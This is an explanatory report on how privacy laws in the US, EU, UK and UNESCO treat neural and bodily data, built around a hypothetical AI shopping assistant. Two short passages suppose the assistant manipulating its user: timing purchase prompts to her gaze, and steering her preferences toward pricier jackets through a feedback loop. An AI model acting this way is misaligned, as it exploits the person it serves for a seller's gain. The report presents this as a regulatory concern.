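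Purpose limits would forbid the company from recording her signals to choose music and then using those recordings to work out which jacket she likes. If every new kind of inference required new consent, it would matter much less that recordings become more revealing over time. But a purpose such as "personalising your experience" would permit almost anything, and the user can't see which inferences the company makes. Companies also have a reason to want broad purposes. An OECD paper described in LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* calls neural data a valuable resource for research, product development and personalisation.

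An opt-in rule means a company can't treat silence as agreement. This helps with settings users would never have noticed, but it helps less when they must either accept everything or not use the product. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues note that Girardi had this kind of contract, because he could not make full use of the headset without accepting the terms.

If the software runs entirely on the user's computer, the company never holds the recordings, so it can't reanalyse them with a better decoder. But the computer could still send out the result, and a few words such as "She wants the blue jacket" are worth more to an advertiser than hours of video of her face. The assistant could also use the inference against her without sending anything, for example by waiting until she looks at the jacket before asking whether she wants to buy it.

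Deletion prevents new inferences from the deleted copy, though it doesn't by itself change a model that has already learned from it. Anonymous data create another difficulty. If a company really can't tell whose recording is whose, it can't find one person's recording to delete it. Anonymisation can therefore protect people's identity while taking away their control. (Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues doubt that Emotiv's data were truly anonymous, and say the company did not explain how its method would prevent someone from identifying users again.)

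If the assistant inferred only whether the user wanted a break, did so on her own computer and deleted the recording within a minute, she could understand fairly well what she was agreeing to. The consent argument is therefore much stronger against open-ended recordings than against sensors in general.

But the safeguards control who learns about a want, not what they do with it. If the user is trying to save money, she might be happy for the assistant to notice that she likes the jacket and still not want help buying it. Her consent to the inference doesn't show that she endorses the desire or wants anyone to act on it.

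### Which laws cover the assistant

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. According to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws on neural data by mid-2026, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont, with a Delaware bill awaiting the governor's decision.

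Neural data is information obtained by measuring the nervous system, which is made up of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body). The laws differ on whether measurements of both parts count as neural data. The table compares how the main laws and proposals would apply to the assistant.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Whether it covers the assistant |
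|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Biological data, including central and peripheral neural data, for identification | Probably only if the data identify the user |
| California, 2025 | Central and peripheral neural data, but not inferences from non-neural information | Probably not as neural data, but perhaps as biometric information |
| California, employers, from 2027 | AI surveillance that infers emotional states or collects neural data | Yes, if an employer uses it to infer emotions |
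| Montana, 2025 | Central and peripheral neural data, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Almost certainly not |
| Connecticut, 2026 | Central neural data only | Not as neural data |
| US MIND Act, proposed | A study of neural data and related bodily data | Yes, but only as a subject of study |
| EU AI Act | AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data | Probably, with a ban at work and in education |
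| UNESCO Recommendation, 2025 | Neural data and other data that can reveal mental states | Yes, but it isn't binding |

Colorado's law unusually covers only biological data that someone uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes" (quoted in Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*). Read literally, this would exclude even brain scans used to infer what people want, if nobody used or intended to use the scans to identify them. Mondaq says it remains to be seen whether the law will apply to other uses. The law might cover the assistant if it recognised the user's face to log her in. When the law applies, companies need opt-in consent and must either renew it every 24 months or let people manage their choices.

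California's definition has no such condition, but it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Whether the assistant's data is neural data then depends on what counts as measuring a nerve. The user could argue that her peripheral nerves influence her heart rate and move her eyes. The company would reply that the watch measures blood flow and the webcam records light, so neither measures nerves directly. The company probably has the better argument. Skin conductance would be a closer case, because only sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands in the palm.

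Under this exclusion, an inference that the user wanted the blue jacket might count as neural data if the company drew it from her EEG, but not if it drew it from her face, however accurate it was. Mondaq notes that the facial data might still qualify as biometric information under California's privacy law. Even then, people have only a limited right to opt out, which doesn't apply to uses needed to provide a service they requested. The company could argue that the user bought a service that infers what she wants.

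Montana's law is clearer because it excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, with pupil dilation, breathing rate and motor activity as examples. Motor activity would include eye movements and smiles. Heart rate isn't among the examples Mondaq quotes, but it is also a physical effect. The law's consent rules are otherwise some of the strongest. A company needs separate consent to sell neural data, use it for marketing, or use it beyond its original purpose. However, Mondaq reports that the law applies only to organisations that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data, which might exclude many headset companies.

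Connecticut's definition of neural data covers only the central nervous system, so it clearly excludes the assistant's data. Most of the state's law took effect on 1 July 2026 (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*). Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* reports that Vermont has recognised a right to neural privacy. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes a Virginia proposal to treat neural data as a kind of biometric data and an Alabama proposal to give it a separate law.

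The MIND Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study how the law should govern neural data. It also mentions "other related data", such as heart rate variability, eye tracking and facial expressions, when companies can use them to infer mental states. The bill therefore describes the assistant better than most state laws do, but it would not itself give the user any new rights against the company.

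### Laws that start from the inference

From 1 January 2027, California's newest law will bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or collect their neural data, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring*. The ban on inferring emotions applies even without a brain sensor, so it could cover an employer who used the assistant's webcam to find out whether staff were bored. The law exempts tools that ensure safety, and its penalties are modest, at up to $500 per violation.

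The EU AI Act also regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This probably includes data on faces, gaze and heart rate, so a system could meet the definition without using a brain sensor. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

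The Act's explanatory text treats happiness, satisfaction and amusement as emotions, but classifies pain and fatigue as physical states. So an employer might be allowed to use the assistant to detect that someone wanted a break because she was tired, but not because she was bored. It is less clear how to classify a preference for a blue jacket over a grey one. A company could argue that a preference is neither an emotion nor an intention, but this would be hard to defend if the software inferred the preference from signs of pleasure.

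Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some lawful uses in criminal investigations. It set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Emotion recognition is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which brings stricter requirements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in July moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date is for uses on that list, so it would apply to the assistant. Until then, a home user in the EU would be entitled to know that the assistant was inferring her emotions, but knowing this would not give her control over which inferences it made. (The EU's general data-protection law would still apply to her personal data.)

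UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its General Conference adopted in November 2025, has the widest scope. According to ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026), it calls for stronger protection for neural data and for other data that could be used to infer mental states, which is exactly the kind of data the assistant has. But UNESCO only asks countries to apply the Recommendation's principles through their own laws, and Stanford Law School notes that it contains no enforceable prohibitions.

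ETV Bharat also suggests that laws may need to separate consent to collect neural data from consent to infer mental states. Its example is earbuds with EEG sensors. A buyer may accept that the earbuds must record brain signals to work without agreeing to let the company build a profile of her mood and attention. Applying that distinction to every bodily signal would answer much of the consent argument, but none of the state definitions of neural data compared here applies it to signals captured by a webcam.

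### Whether neural data needs special protection

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. He objects that many state definitions of neural data cover only the central nervous system. Even if every state included peripheral nerves, he argues, the laws would fall short of lawmakers' goal of protecting the privacy of the mind, because companies can learn a lot about people's minds from data that have nothing to do with nerves. He concludes that lawmakers must rethink how they regulate personal data in general.

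The studies of brain scans and purchases give him surprisingly strong support. In both the shopping and crowdfunding experiments, people's ratings predicted their own decisions far better than their scans did. A law that protected the scans but not the ratings would have protected the less revealing data. The experiments were small and compared scans with answers people had knowingly given, but they show that brain data need not be the most informative data a company has.

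There is still a case for a special category for brain data. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, commissioned a citizens' jury of 20 people on how to manage neurotechnology. The report on their discussions was published on 22 July. According to Mondaq, the jurors were surprised that brain data don't automatically get the extra protection UK law gives to sensitive information such as health data. They supported a new legal category because brain data can capture subconscious thoughts and intentions that people can't fully control. They also wanted opt-in consent and strongly opposed using neural data to infer preferences or moods for targeted advertising. They considered technical requirements, such as storing data on the device, more realistic than expecting people to manage complicated consent forms.

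A jury of twenty people can't represent the whole public, but it has time to discuss a subject that most survey respondents would be hearing about for the first time. The UK government can add new kinds of data to the specially protected list without a whole new data law. Lawmakers could create a clear category before the decoders improve, so that companies know which recordings need extra care.

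However, the jurors' main reason supports a wider category than the one they proposed, because people can't fully control their pupils or pulse either. If lack of control justifies special protection for an EEG recording, it seems to justify some protection for the assistant's recordings too. Brain recordings may eventually reveal much more than these other signals, as the work on inner speech suggests. That is a good reason for especially strict protection of implants that decode speech, but a weaker reason to treat a simple EEG headband differently from a camera that tracks the face and eyes.

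One difficulty with Solove's position is that ordinary life depends on inferences about what people want. A bookseller who recommends a detective novel to a customer because she has bought others has inferred a preference from her behaviour. Requiring express consent for this would be absurd, so a broader law would have to distinguish harmless inferences from those that need limits. It could distinguish them by setting, as the workplace bans do, or by whether the person would expect the inference. Broad rules are also harder to pass. In autumn 2026, California's governor vetoed a bill to ban the sale and sharing of all sensitive personal information, calling it "a step too far", according to Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026). He signed a bill that lets people delete data a business obtained about them from others, starting in 2027.

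Lawmakers could protect neural data now and also restrict certain inferences, whatever sensor the data comes from. California has begun to do both for employees. They will have more protection from an assistant that reads their emotions at work than from the same assistant at home.

### Systems that learn from the reactions they cause

Most of these rules apply to a piece of data or a single inference. *Governing neuro-AI*, a statement of 8 September 2026 from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, which advises the European Commission, argues that this scope is too narrow. It recommends looking at the whole infrastructure that companies use to collect brain data and act on them, including devices, models, cloud services and business practices. The group is especially concerned about feedback loops, in which a system infers a person's mental state, adapts what it does, and so shapes the state it will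 measure next.

The assistant could create such a loop without breaking a purpose limit. Suppose it shows the user ten jackets and she smiles slightly at an expensive one. The next day it shows her more expensive jackets, and after a month she has come to prefer them. Each inference may have been accurate, and she may have agreed to all of them. A regulator who checked only for consent to each recording would miss the gradual change in what she wanted.

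The group defines neuro-AI as AI combined with neurotechnology, so an assistant with only a webcam and a watch would fall outside its definition, although the loop works the same way with those sensors as with neural ones. The group also acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed, and asks for governance in proportion to both present and plausible future capabilities. That caution is reasonable, because the experiments that timed people's decisions by their gaze found only small effects, and no participant used the system for months.

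Regulators could require evidence on this before companies sell such assistants widely. One group of volunteers could use the assistant with its sensors on and another with them off. After six months, researchers could ask both groups which purchases they were glad they made and which they regretted. If the group with the sensors on bought more but regretted a larger share of their purchases, the sensors would have made the assistant better at getting people to buy things but not at finding what they wanted.
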